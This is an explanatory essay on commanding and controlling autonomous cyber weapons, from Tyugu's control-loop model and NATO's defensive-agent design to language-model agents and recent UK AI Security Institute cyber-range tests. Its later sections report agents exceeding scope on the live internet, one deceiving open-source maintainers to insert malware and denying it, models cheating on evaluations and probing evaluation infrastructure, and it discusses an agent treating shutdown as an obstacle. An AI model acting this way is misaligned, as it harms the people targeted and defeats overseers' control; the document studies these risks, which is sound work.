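# Command and control of autonomous cyber weapons, and why oversight gets harder as the software grows more capable

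## What is a cyber weapon, and what does it mean to command one?

A cyber weapon is software used to disrupt, damage or take over computer systems, or to fight other software that does so. In military command and control, a commander directs forces by stating an aim, setting limits on how to pursue it, watching the results and correcting course. Those forces have traditionally been people, but some cyber weapons choose their own steps towards a goal, inside networks that their commanders can only partly see. Can a commander direct such software the way they direct soldiers?

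The Estonian computer scientist Enn Tyugu (1935–2020, also spelled Tõugu) concluded in a short 2012 paper, "Command and Control of Cyber Weapons", that software becomes harder to control as it becomes more intelligent. He presented the paper in Tallinn at the yearly conference of NATO's cyber defence centre, where, according to AFP's report *Cyber experts warn of 'intelligent weapons'* (2012), he also warned that programs built to defend against malware might start a conflict themselves. His February 2013 paper, *Situation awareness and control errors of cyber weapons*, covered known cases of cyber weapons misbehaving. Lawyers came to the subject later. NATO's centre published Liivoja and Väljataga's book *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* in 2021. An Australian Army paper, *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, noted that Australia was investing in such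 software and found the core legal issues no different from those of cyber operations in general.

### Weapons and agents

Definitions of a cyber weapon differ mainly in how much harm they require. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, requires that the software be capable, by design or intent, of causing injury to persons or objects, as paraphrased in Route Fifty's *Cyber weapons* (2015). The political scientist Thomas Rid's definition, which the National Security Archive's *Cyber weapons* adopts, covers code that someone uses, or designs for use, to threaten or cause physical, functional or mental harm to structures, systems or living beings. Including functional harm makes this definition much broader, since a program that stops a port's booking system from working would qualify even if nobody is hurt. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*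 defines the term more broadly still, as any software application that its makers intend to have specific negative effects on a target's computers, communications or information, such as altering data.

The broad definitions suit the question of control best, because a commander who cannot restrain a program has a problem whether it damages machinery or data. Definitions that depend on intent are also hard for outsiders to apply. As Route Fifty pointed out, the attacker's identity and purpose may be unknowable, and the effects often spread further than the attacker intended.

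*Cyber-Weapons* (Rid and McBurney, 2012) places cyber weapons, broadly defined, on a range from generic tools with little destructive potential to specific, highly destructive weapons. Rid and McBurney hypothesize that more destructive weapons require more time, money and intelligence work, and probably have fewer possible targets and a lower risk of collateral damage. If they are right, the most destructive weapons are also the most narrowly targeted, which helps whoever has to control them. This trade-off may not hold for software that can adapt to a target after reaching it.

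Offensive use means acting against someone else's systems, while defensive use means protecting one's own, which can include attacking hostile software. Tyugu's example was a project that Japan's Defence Ministry reportedly began in 2008 to develop a self-replicating virus that would find and eliminate other viruses. Its purpose was defensive, but a program that copies itself and deletes other software would look like a weapon to anyone whose network it spread to.

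An agent is software that observes its environment, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out without an order for each step. Tyugu used a deliberately loose definition, which required proactivity, the ability to communicate, and reactivity, by which he meant the ability to make some decisions and to act. He added that an agent in cyberspace also needs some adaptability, because it has to observe the computer it has landed on and use what it finds there. Many cyber weapons are not agents in this sense. A program that wipes a disk at a fixed hour, for example, makes no choices. Tyugu's main example of malware with the properties of an agent was Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment.

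### Two meanings of "command and control"

The phrase has a military meaning and an engineering one, and writing on cyber weapons often slides between them.

In the military sense, command and control is an activity. The US Department of Defense's definition, which Alberts and Hayes (2006) quote in *Understanding Command and Control*, begins "The exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander". Alberts and Hayes found this of limited use because it lets one check that a commander exists, but not how well the commander is doing the job, except by whether the mission succeeded. They preferred to describe command and control by its purpose, which is to focus the efforts of many people, organisations and resources on an objective.

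Security engineers also use "command and control" to describe a piece of equipment. Since the late 1990s, criminals have programmed infected computers to connect to a server, announce that they are available and wait for instructions. Engineers call this server a "command and control server". The network of infected computers is a botnet, and each computer in it is a bot. "Control channel" is a clearer name for the link through which software receives orders and sends reports.

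An operator can have a perfect control channel to a program and still know very little about what it is doing. The operator can also lose contact with a program after giving it excellent orders.

### The control loop

Tyugu borrowed his model of command and control from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system in a desired state. In the model, control produces behaviours, which produce effects. The effects produce information about the situation, which returns to control so that it can adjust the next instruction to the results of the last. Command sets the aim and the limits, and communicates with control in both directions.

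A thermostat is the simplest working case, and Alberts and Hayes used it to introduce their own model. Command is the choice of a temperature. Control is the translation of that choice into rules: heater on when the room falls to one set temperature, off when it rises to another, and the reverse for the air conditioner. The running heater is the behaviour, the warming of the room is the effect, and the thermometer reading is the situation information. The room follows a short equation:

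T(t) = T(t − Δt) + ∂(t − Δt)

Here T(t) is the temperature at time t, Δt is a short interval, and ∂ is the heat the room gained or lost during that interval, measured in degrees. The gain or loss depends on the heater, the room and the conditions outside. Anyone who knows these can calculate the temperature at every later moment and predict how often the room will stray from its target.

Alberts and Hayes then made the example harder by changing the aim from a temperature to comfort. No instrument measures comfort, so the designer has to combine several physical readings into an estimate, watch the occupants for sweating and chattering teeth, or ask them. Next, they let the occupants adjust the heating, windows and lights. One person's action can now cancel another's, so the occupants need some way to delegate, negotiate or collaborate. The loop keeps the same shape, but nobody can calculate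 the outcome from a single equation.

Military aims are more like comfort than temperature, because they are hard to measure directly. Tyugu made this point when he contrasted classical control, where information about the situation is usually just a set of values, with military action, where understanding the situation can be a hard intellectual problem. No single measurement shows whether an agent has fulfilled an order such as "put the radar network out of action for an hour and leave the hospital's systems alone". Tyugu also observed that an adversary can, in principle, attack any link in the control loop.

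### Seven functions of a commander

The loop describes how information moves. To describe what a commander does, Tyugu used a list of seven functions from Alberts and Hayes, who started with four and added two for leadership and one for resources. Tyugu cited the list to show how much of command depends on human factors, and he did not match the functions to software one by one. The right-hand column below is an attempt to do so.

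| Function | With people | Nearest counterpart in software |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing intent | Stating the objective and the acceptable risk | The goal or instruction that an operator enters |
| Determining roles, responsibilities and relationships | Deciding who does what, and with whom | Dividing tasks among programs and setting which may exchange messages |
| Establishing rules and constraints | Schedules, rules of engagement | The authorised scope: permitted targets, systems and actions |
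| Monitoring and assessing | Noticing change and adjusting to it | Activity logs, status messages, alarms |
| Inspiring, motivating and engendering trust | Making people willing to contribute and to rely on one another | None for motivation; operators still have to decide how far to trust the software |
| Training and education | Building skill and understanding | Partial: programming, machine learning, testing |
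| Provisioning | Allocating people, money and equipment | Computing power, network access, tools |

Five of the seven have an obvious counterpart in software: intent, roles, rules, monitoring and provisioning. The two human ones match only weakly, and software at first seems better off without them, because a program doesn't need encouragement or lose motivation.

Human forces use training and shared culture to fill the gaps in their orders. Alberts and Hayes argued that a statement of intent must include a position on risk to be meaningful. A commander can leave the risk unstated only when the situation is normal and education, training and doctrine already supply the understanding. They also observed that some rules vary with the operation, while others are more or less fixed because they come from human nature or the culture of a profession. A soldier told to "secure the building" follows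 many of these fixed rules without being told to. A program has only what its developers built or trained into it, so a commander of software must state much more or find out what the developers assumed.

Alberts and Hayes also warned against judging command by results. The enemy and the available means affect the outcome too, so good command can fail and incompetent command can succeed. They proposed asking how well the commander performed each function. The same applies to commanding software. If an agent disables its target after crossing three networks it was not authorised to enter, the mission has succeeded even though the commander failed to set or enforce constraints.

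### A simple case: Golden Cash

Criminals were using automated command and control before armed forces wrote papers about it. Tyugu's worked example was Golden Cash, a botnet and trading platform that its owners developed in 2008 and the security firm Finjan uncovered in 2009. Finjan (2009) described a market in which criminals bought and sold access to infected computers, so a machine that used to yield a profit once could be sold repeatedly. Mills reported in *'Golden Cash' botnet-leasing network uncovered* (2009) that buyers paid between $5 and $100 to have their malware installed on 1,000 machines.

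The Golden Cash loop began when a person visited a legitimate website that criminals had tampered with, which infected the person's computer. The malware sent a message to the Golden Cash server, which credited the account of whoever had spread the infection. The server then sent back its first instruction, to install a program that stole passwords for file-transfer accounts. From then on, the computer remained in a pool, and buyers on a separate website bid to use it.

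Golden Cash had every part of Tyugu's model. The owners and buyers supplied the command, the server exercised control, the installation was the behaviour, the stolen passwords were the effect, and the message back to the server was the situation information. The infected machine made no choices and installed whatever the server specified. The server set prices and reused bots automatically, so the owners did not have to supervise each transaction. Golden Cash could run with little human attention and remain predictable because its instructions were fixed.

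Simple bots are also easy to take over. In 2011 the FBI and the non-profit Internet Systems Consortium seized control of a botnet called Coreflood under a US court order and sent shutdown commands to the infected computers. Tyugu took this as an example of how easily a command and control server can change hands. He noted that by 2012 botnets were moving from one central server to hierarchies or to peer-to-peer control, in which bots pass instructions among themselves. That arrangement needs more intelligent software and more complex cooperation.

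### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the level of human control over the software. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before the software takes it. With a human on the loop, the software acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the software acts with nobody approving its actions or watching to stop it.

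*On Cyber Warfare Command and Control Systems*, an earlier attempt by Howes, Mezzino and Sarkesain to carry military command into network defence, gives examples that fit the first two phrases, although it does not use them. The defence organisations it describes had a human in the loop, because a local team that suspected an attack often needed permission from a higher level before it could contain the damage, for instance by splitting the network into segments or shutting down a service. Howes and his co-authors thought this a poor arrangement because warnings took hours or days to pass through the hierarchy, while cyber battles usually last seconds to minutes.

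In their prototype, a team responsible for finding weaknesses sent out software patrols made up of mobile agents, which are programs that move from one computer to another. The agents looked for unauthorised modems and for machines without the required security fixes. No one approved individual inspections, but the agents sent back their findings as messages, which the team used to follow the patrol. This is a human on the loop, provided the team can also call the patrol back.

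The standard example of a human out of the loop is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency held in 2016. Computer systems attacked and defended software with no human help during play. The winner, Mayhem, found and repaired flaws in its own software and exploited flaws in its opponents'.

A weapon can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, a person may choose the target, watch the weapon approach it, and play no part in the last few seconds.

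### The dangers on Tyugu's list

In a 2012 abstract, Tyugu lists four dangers that arise when the bot at the end of the loop starts to make choices. Such an agent may misunderstand the computer or network around it, and so base its plans on a false picture. It may misinterpret a command and do something its commander didn't intend. It may lose contact, so that nobody can redirect it. And several agents may form an unwanted coalition, cooperating in ways that no commander ordered.

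The body of the paper lists the dangers a little differently from the abstract. It includes misinterpreted commands and misunderstood situations, but adds "unexpected emotions". Tyugu said that the agents of his day had no emotions. He meant the priorities by which an agent decides what to do first. A false alarm can push the wrong task to the top, much as a frightened person panics. The paper discusses coalitions separately, with agents working in groups, and mentions loss of contact there only briefly, as the condition under which an agent might have to destroy itself. The abstract of Tyugu's 2013 paper keeps only two risk factors, misunderstood commands and misinterpreted situations.

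In his 2012 paper, Tyugu argued from the properties of agents, a few real cases and an invented scenario set in 2030 and 2045, and reported no experiment of his own. He considered it practically impossible to prove by formal methods that an intelligent cyber weapon is safe for its own users. He recommended strict constraints on behaviour and careful testing instead, but conceded that nobody would be able to verify that an agent keeps to its constraints.

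## What changes when the weapon makes its own plans?

A planning agent receives an aim and works out its own instructions, whereas a bot in the Golden Cash network carried out whatever instruction the server sent it. In his paper for NATO CCD COE's *2012 4th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, Tyugu expected commanders to give planning agents only the most general goals and a few initial commands, and the agents to develop the specific goals and the detailed plan. Many small decisions would pass from people to software, and the agent's design determines which ones.

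### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Tyugu described a design for software agents called belief-desire-intention, which computer scientists adopted from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people reason about what to do. The design separates the agent's picture of the situation from how it makes and carries out plans.

The terms "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions" come from psychology, but here each refers to ordinary data. Beliefs are the agent's record of the situation, such as which programs are running and what its last action changed, and they can be wrong. Desires are descriptions of situations the agent should bring about. The agent compares its beliefs with its desires, and the differences give it possible goals. Intentions are the goals it commits to pursuing. For each intention, the agent either takes a plan from a library or builds one from its beliefs. Tyugu thought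 the design fairly straightforward to program, apart from the planning.

Suppose a commander orders an agent to keep a supply server available. The agent might proceed like this:

| Step | What the agent does | Choices the commander did not make |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Finds that the server takes nine seconds to answer and that most requests come from one repair depot | What to measure, and whether the depot's traffic is an attack or a busy morning |
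| Desires | Translates "available" into "answers within two seconds" | The time limit, and whether all users count equally |
| Goals | Finds two ways to close the gap: fewer requests or more capacity | Which remedies to consider |
| Intentions | Commits to reducing the requests | Putting speed ahead of service to the depot |
| Plan | Blocks the depot's address and checks the response time again | Who loses access, for how long, and whether anyone warns them |

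The response time falls to one second, so by its own measure the agent has carried out the order, but the depot can no longer order spare parts. The agent's measurements were accurate, its software worked as designed, and it didn't misread the order. The commander had never said whose access mattered, and a human administrator would probably have telephoned the depot before cutting it off. A rule against blocking friendly users would have prevented this plan, but the agent would still have chosen among the remaining ones.

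### Agents that model themselves

An agent's planning becomes more powerful when its model of the world includes itself. Tyugu called this reflection and distinguished two kinds. In procedural reflection, the software uses data about its own state to change its behaviour, or even its own program. In declarative reflection, the agent plans using a model of its situation that includes a model of itself. Tyugu thought this self-model could become the basis for a kind of consciousness, but he warned against automatically applying the laws of human behaviour to agents.

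With declarative reflection, an agent protecting the supply server can represent itself as one of the programs using the server's memory, and plan to pause its own scans when the server is slow. It can also work out that the server will lose its protection if someone switches the agent off. Its planner may then treat a shutdown as an obstacle to the goal, unless its developers have ruled that out. A goal and an accurate model of its own part in achieving it are enough for this to happen, even if the agent has no fear of death.

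An agent with several goals also has to rank them. Tyugu proposed a simple model of how his "emotions" might do this in future agents. Let p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ be the agent's priorities, which influence the goals it selects, its immediate reactions and its interpretation of inputs. Their number, n, is large. Tyugu sorted them into a much smaller number of groups, e₁, e₂, ..., eₖ, so that the priorities within a group depend on the agent's state in a similar way. If s is that state, the agent needs only k functions:

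f₁(s), f₂(s), ..., fₖ(s)

Each function fᵢ calculates all the priorities in group eᵢ. An agent with 300 priorities might have a single "alarm" function for the 80 that concern attacks, with the number of failed log-ins as one input. If a user forgets a password and tries ten times, the function's value rises and all 80 priorities change together. The agent may then rank blocking above asking and classify ambiguous traffic as hostile.

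This arrangement helps developers, who can study a handful of functions instead of hundreds of separate priorities. But one bad input can also change the agent's behaviour in many ways at once. Tyugu suggested that the groups might also influence one another, which would make the result even harder to predict. The model was his guess about where the technology was going, and he didn't report building one.

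### NATO's design for a defensive agent

A NATO research group began work in 2016 on a much more detailed design. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes a template that countries could use to build compatible agents. The agent would run on a military platform such as a vehicle or a drone, search for hostile software that had already got in, and destroy or weaken it. At the time, the group knew of no agent with these capabilities.

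The agent's main functions follow much the same order as belief-desire-intention. Sensing collects logs, network traffic and data about the agent's own health. World state identification compares the data with patterns of normal and abnormal behaviour, and labels programs as friend or foe. Planning proposes responses, action selection picks one, and action execution carries it out, monitors the effects and adjusts. Two other functions let the agent negotiate with other agents and learn from experience. All of these functions draw on stored data about the agent's goals, the current and past state of the world, and how the world tends to change.

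Kott and colleagues describe planning with two functions. The first, fₐ, takes the current state of the world and returns the actions possible in it. The second, f_w, takes a state and an action and returns the states that might follow, perhaps with probabilities. The agent applies them in turn to build a tree of possible futures.

In their example, a vehicle is in combat when the agent notices an altered system file and an unfamiliar radio transmission. The first function returns three options: do nothing, shut down a radio, or shut down the whole computer system. The second predicts that shutting down the radio might leave the file altered and a weapon system malfunctioning. The agent would extend the tree from there.

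These trees soon become unmanageable. With 1,000 possible actions at each of three steps, there are a billion sequences to compare. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent will probably have to prune the tree, which means discarding some options before any person or software has fully evaluated them.

During action selection, the agent then compares the surviving plans on effectiveness, speed and risk. It may have several goals, such as protecting the vehicle's data, keeping the crew safe and completing the mission, and their relative importance can change with the state of the mission. The agent can wait for more plans when there is no emergency, but in an emergency it takes one of the first it finds, so it deliberates least in combat, when a mistake could do the most harm.

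Learning also raises the question of who sets the agent's aim. Kott and colleagues consider an agent that does no learning during a mission, one that learns about enemy software without this affecting its behaviour, and one that learns fully, so that its own goals and policies change as the mission goes on. They also discuss agents that learn their reward function, the formula that scores how good an outcome is. They call this a big step towards complete autonomy and concede that the added flexibility may not suit every use. A commander could give such an agent a clear order at the start of a mission and find by the end that it was pursuing a somewhat different aim.

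### The case for leaving people out

The design lets a human controller observe, direct and modify the agent. But Kott and colleagues expect remote control to be impossible much of the time, because the enemy will jam communications or the vehicle will keep radio silence to avoid detection. They also think it unrealistic to expect soldiers on board to have the skill or time for cyber defence, and some vehicles will have nobody on board.

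Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, bases the argument on the number of devices and the speed of battle, as well as on lost contact. A future army brigade might contain several orders of magnitude more connected devices than today's, and the surrounding city might hold a million per square kilometre. Robots would make battles faster, and soldiers would be scarce and busy with other things. Kott concludes that relying on human cyber defenders will become untenable. People would directly control the agents, if at all, only when deciding whether to allow a specific destructive action.

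This is a forecast from the chair of the NATO group, who supports it with reasoning about future wars rather than trials. Much of the need for software defenders would arise because armies chose to fill the battlefield with intelligent machines, and an army that fielded fewer of them would have less to defend. The argument from jamming is stronger, but it applies mainly to vehicles and units at the front. It gives much less reason to remove people from defending a headquarters network with reliable connections and trained staff. Kott also acknowledged that the AI of 2018 could not yet operate intelligently on the battlefield he described.

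Kott and colleagues write that nobody can guarantee the agent's actions will leave friendly computers and data intact. The agent might break the computer it is defending, disable important software or delete data. They say commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction that enemy software could cause if the agent did nothing. As safeguards, they confine destructive actions to the computer where the agent resides, subject to rules of engagement, and let the agent copy itself only in exceptional circumstances, and only to friendly computers.

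Some of the requirements also conflict with human control. The agent has to hide from enemy software, so its design includes stealth, camouflage and self-preservation. Reading a sensor can reveal the agent's presence, so Kott and colleagues suggest that an agent that needs to stay hidden should read sensors only on demand, though they note that this could cut it off from outside orders. They list how and why people should overrule an agent's goals as an open research problem, along with whether agents should be able to set their own goals on the battlefield. They also ask whether the usual methods of checking software apply to what an agent has learned.

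### Twenty-eight seconds

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) includes a short scenario showing how such an agent might work, which the NATO report reprints. The timings in it are only illustrative.

A defensive agent called Blue-17 protects a device such as a phone. A hostile agent, Red-35, gets in unnoticed, and within a fraction of a second Blue-17 detects suspicious activity and requests instructions from its command node. After three seconds without an answer, it sends a request to two fellow agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23. By the tenth second it has received no reply, so it makes its own plan. It diverts Red-35 into a decoy system where it can observe it, because it may have misidentified the threat.

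At 23 seconds, a late reply with an invalid signature arrives from Blue-23. Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 may be compromised. Five seconds later, Blue-17 quarantines Blue-23 and then overwrites it with a copy of itself.

Blue-17 treats a suspected enemy cautiously, but it removes a fellow agent because of one bad signature. In the account of the last steps, "may be compromised" becomes "has been compromised", although no new evidence has arrived. Blue-17 has also taken a destructive action on someone else's device, which seems to conflict with the NATO group's rule that agents may take such actions only on their own devices. The replacement is meant to be a success here, but the same decision would remove a healthy defender if a fault had damaged the signature in transit.

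De Lucia and co-authors recognised the danger of agents spreading too freely and proposed, among other measures, requiring several nodes to agree before an agent could copy itself to a new device. They also warned that Blue-17 might learn from the episode that requests to the command node are useless, since its own had achieved nothing.

### Agents built to attack

Alessandro Guarino, who later helped write the NATO report, considered the offensive side in a paper for NATO CCD COE's *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*. His definition of an autonomous intelligent agent is stricter than Tyugu's and has six parts. The agent belongs to a particular environment, senses and acts on it, pursues a goal, and keeps operating over time. It also has an internal model of its surroundings and a way of measuring how well it is doing, and it can learn, revising its model and possibly its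 goals and preferences.

Guarino found that Stuxnet did not meet this standard, arguing that it had no representation of its environment, no continuity of action and no ability to learn. It selected the systems it attacked, but its programmers had fixed the criteria in advance. Tyugu had counted it as an agent because it analysed its surroundings and behaved accordingly. The two disagree mostly about how much software must do to count as an agent. Guarino's test is more useful to a commander because it sets apart software with fixed targeting criteria, which someone can at least read before launch. In 2013, Guarino knew of no true autonomous agents in use, at least from unclassified sources.

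Guarino expected autonomous agents to begin with reconnaissance. An agent would explore a network, find weaknesses it could exploit and plan its way in. It could respond to the defenders' countermeasures and choose particular documents to take. The attacker would need much less information in advance, because the agent would gather its own. Guarino thought this would make attacks more attractive. It also reverses the usual order of military planning, in which people study a target before deciding how to attack it.

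Guarino called command and control of autonomous agents a difficult problem. He thought the main task was to state the goals and targets precisely before the mission, as in a military briefing. He also expected commanders to be tempted to give agents some freedom over targets of opportunity. The people who built an agent might not know in advance which technique it would use, or even which system it would attack, which would make it easier for a state to deny responsibility.

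Guarino was more optimistic about setting boundaries. He thought precise targeting should not be difficult for purely software agents, because developers could limit them to certain network addresses or describe the target's technical characteristics. This is convincing as long as the limits are separate from the part of the agent that learns. An agent as he defined it could revise its goals, and a boundary written only as a goal might change with them. A separate program that blocks all traffic outside the permitted addresses would be much more dependable, but an attacker can rarely install one on someone else's network.

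The defensive agent has an advantage here. Kott and colleagues point out that most army systems have precisely defined operating conditions, so developers can record what normal operation looks like before a mission. An offensive agent starts with a partial picture of a network that its opponents own and can change.

### What language models replace

The agents in these papers have separate parts for beliefs, goals and plans. Many newer agents instead use a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text and then trained further to follow instructions. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program connects it to tools such as a command line. The model receives an instruction and writes an action. The surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next action. This repeats until the model outputs that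 the task is finished or the surrounding program stops it.

The parts of the older design are still recognisable. The beliefs are the text in the model's context and what it learned in training. The explicit goal is replaced by the operator's instruction and by general habits from training that nobody has listed. No one has to write a plan library, because the model can compose plans for situations its developers never considered. This is the main reason such agents are so much more flexible than earlier ones.

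Commanders and testers can also inspect less when the weapon makes its own plans. With a plan library, someone can read every plan, delete the ones that involve blocking friendly users and know that the agent will not pick them. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to "block the depot". Developers can train the model to avoid an action, or they can withhold the tool the action requires, but they can't go through its possible plans one by one. The model also has no table of priorities to show why it ranked one action above another.

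Some things are easier to follow than before, because an operator can read the instruction, the commands and the results, and many models write out their reasoning in plain language before they act. That text can be very informative, but it isn't a reliable record of how the model made its choice. The older design had opaque parts too. Kott and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a trained neural network could replace the entire planning tree, which would have hidden the plans the agent considered and rejected.

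### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The report described a group that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

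Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. They approved the move from reconnaissance to active attack, for example, and decided which data to take. If this is right, the operators made the largest decisions themselves and left most of the steps between them to the software. Claude sometimes overstated its findings or reported log-in details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

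Several security researchers doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler found it hard to believe that attackers were getting so much more out of the models than everyone else. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

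The figure of 80 to 90 per cent deserves particular caution because it could refer to commands, hours or tasks, and outsiders cannot recalculate it. It is also a poor measure of who was in command, since one decision to proceed can matter more than a thousand automated scans. Anthropic's account of the division of labour is plausible, but it relies on the company's own reading of its records.

### Tests on simulated networks

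Controlled tests are a better measure of what these agents can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, runs these tests on ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and the institute estimated that these would take a human expert about 20 hours.

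In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. More capable models have appeared since, so these figures are best read as a minimum for present capability.

The range was easier to attack than a well-defended network in some important ways. It had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The results therefore show that an agent can plan and carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network without a person directing each step, but not how often it would succeed against people trying to stop it.

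## How can an agent misinterpret its orders?

An agent that can plan a long attack without help can plan the wrong one if it misinterprets its orders. In his 2012 paper for NATO CCD COE, Tyugu suggested that misinterpreted commands may be the most common danger in controlling such software, and in principle the easiest to avoid. They occur when nobody has sufficiently verified the language commanders use to instruct the agent. In the simplest case that language is a protocol, a fixed set of messages with rules about their order. Computer scientists have methods for verifying protocols, though Tyugu considered the task complicated. Anything richer than fixed-format messages raises problems of meaning, so he advised keeping the language as simple as possible.

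Developers have since done the opposite by building language-model agents that take orders in ordinary language, which has no complete list of permitted messages. They had good reason to, since an operator can describe a new task without waiting for a programmer to define a command for it. But this makes misinterpretation, which Tyugu considered the easiest danger to avoid, much harder to prevent.

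An agent can misinterpret its orders in several ways, and simpler language helps with some much more than others. A message may be damaged or ambiguous. The agent may understand the message but not know the limits its commander left unsaid. It may carry out the order as worded, but by means the commander would have forbidden. Or an enemy may have taken over the channel and sent the order.

Suppose an intruder's program turns up on two computers in the planning office of a naval dockyard, PLAN-07 and PLAN-12. The dockyard's network has 400 computers, some of which schedule the cranes. The watch officer sends a defensive agent the order "Neutralise the threat on this network". The order can fail in all four ways.

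### Damaged and ambiguous orders

Damage to an order in transit is the easiest problem to fix. The sender attaches a short number calculated from the message, and the agent repeats the calculation. If interference turns PLAN-07 into PLAN-01, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, and the agent can ask for the message again.

An order can pass this check and still be ambiguous. "Neutralise" could mean deleting the program, disconnecting the computers or feeding the intruder false data. "The threat" could be the program, the user account it runs under or the person behind it. "This network" could mean only the computers inside the dockyard, or it could include a contractor's computers connected to them. Together, these meanings give 18 possible readings of a six-word order. A good subordinate would ask which one the officer meant. Developers can design an agent to ask too, but a language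 model often picks the most likely reading and proceeds without asking.

Some recent failures began earlier, when people wrote the order. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) misconfigured the prompt in some test runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve its task without going beyond the intended scope.

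The agents received these messages exactly as written, so verifying the protocol would not have helped. Someone had to compare the orders with the actual test environment. AISI has since added checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route.

### Limits that nobody stated

Now suppose the agent reads the dockyard order correctly, as an instruction to remove the intruder's program. It finds that the program came from the contractor's server, so it breaks into that server and deletes the original. The officer never ruled this out, because nobody on the dockyard's staff would have considered doing it.

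AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, from July tests comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all, and gave each agent a security challenge. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
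|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about a fifth of its runs, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented other people to vouch for the code. When a member of the public identified the code as malware, the agent denied it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the agent then replaced the malicious part with a new version while claiming to have corrected an accident. A maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it said that in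 several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. To measure the models' full ability, it had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests. The public can't use the models in this configuration. The agents did not have to escape from a closed environment, unlike those in the Hugging Face intrusion the same month.

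AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. It explained that such instructions had not previously seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people intend. AISI relied on this training to fill the gaps in its orders, as education and doctrine do for soldiers, but in ten runs the training failed to do so.

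The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the attacks entirely unsurprising, given that AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the filters. Those two conditions made the attacks possible but don't fully explain them, since the other 112 runs had the same conditions. The misconfigured prompts don't fully explain them either, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

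It is also unclear how far the agent misunderstood a limit in these cases. It tried to cover its tracks, which suggests that it could predict what people would object to. But deceiving a simulated defender can be legitimate in a hacking exercise, and AISI could not establish how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it thought the maintainers were characters in the exercise, a rule against deceiving real people might not have stopped it.

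Better training might lead agents to respect more of the limits that their orders leave unstated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported in October that newer models had behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why. Training could have improved, or the models could have recognised that they were being tested. A commander would need to know which, because an agent that respects unstated limits only during tests could ignore them on a mission.

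### The letter of the order

The watch officer might try to remove the ambiguity by specifying a measurable result: "Report when the scanner finds no hostile program." The agent could satisfy this order by adding the hostile program to the scanner's list of trusted software. The next scan would find nothing even though the program was still there.

Evaluators regularly see this kind of behaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines tests in which a model has to hack through a simulated network to find a hidden string of characters, while staying within a defined scope and following a set of rules. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the scope or took a forbidden action as a shortcut to its goal. A separate language model read each run's reasoning and actions and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI checked this monitor against examples people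 had identified by hand, and treated the results as a lower bound because the monitor may have missed some cases.

Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. Common methods included searching the internet for the answer, attacking a computer that wasn't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the solution. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledged it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

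Some of these attempts may have been honest misreadings. When AISI asked the models about their actions afterwards, the models described those actions as wrong less than half the time. Even models that acknowledged what they had done often called it permitted, which AISI thought might reflect genuine misunderstanding. But in some cases a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took it anyway.

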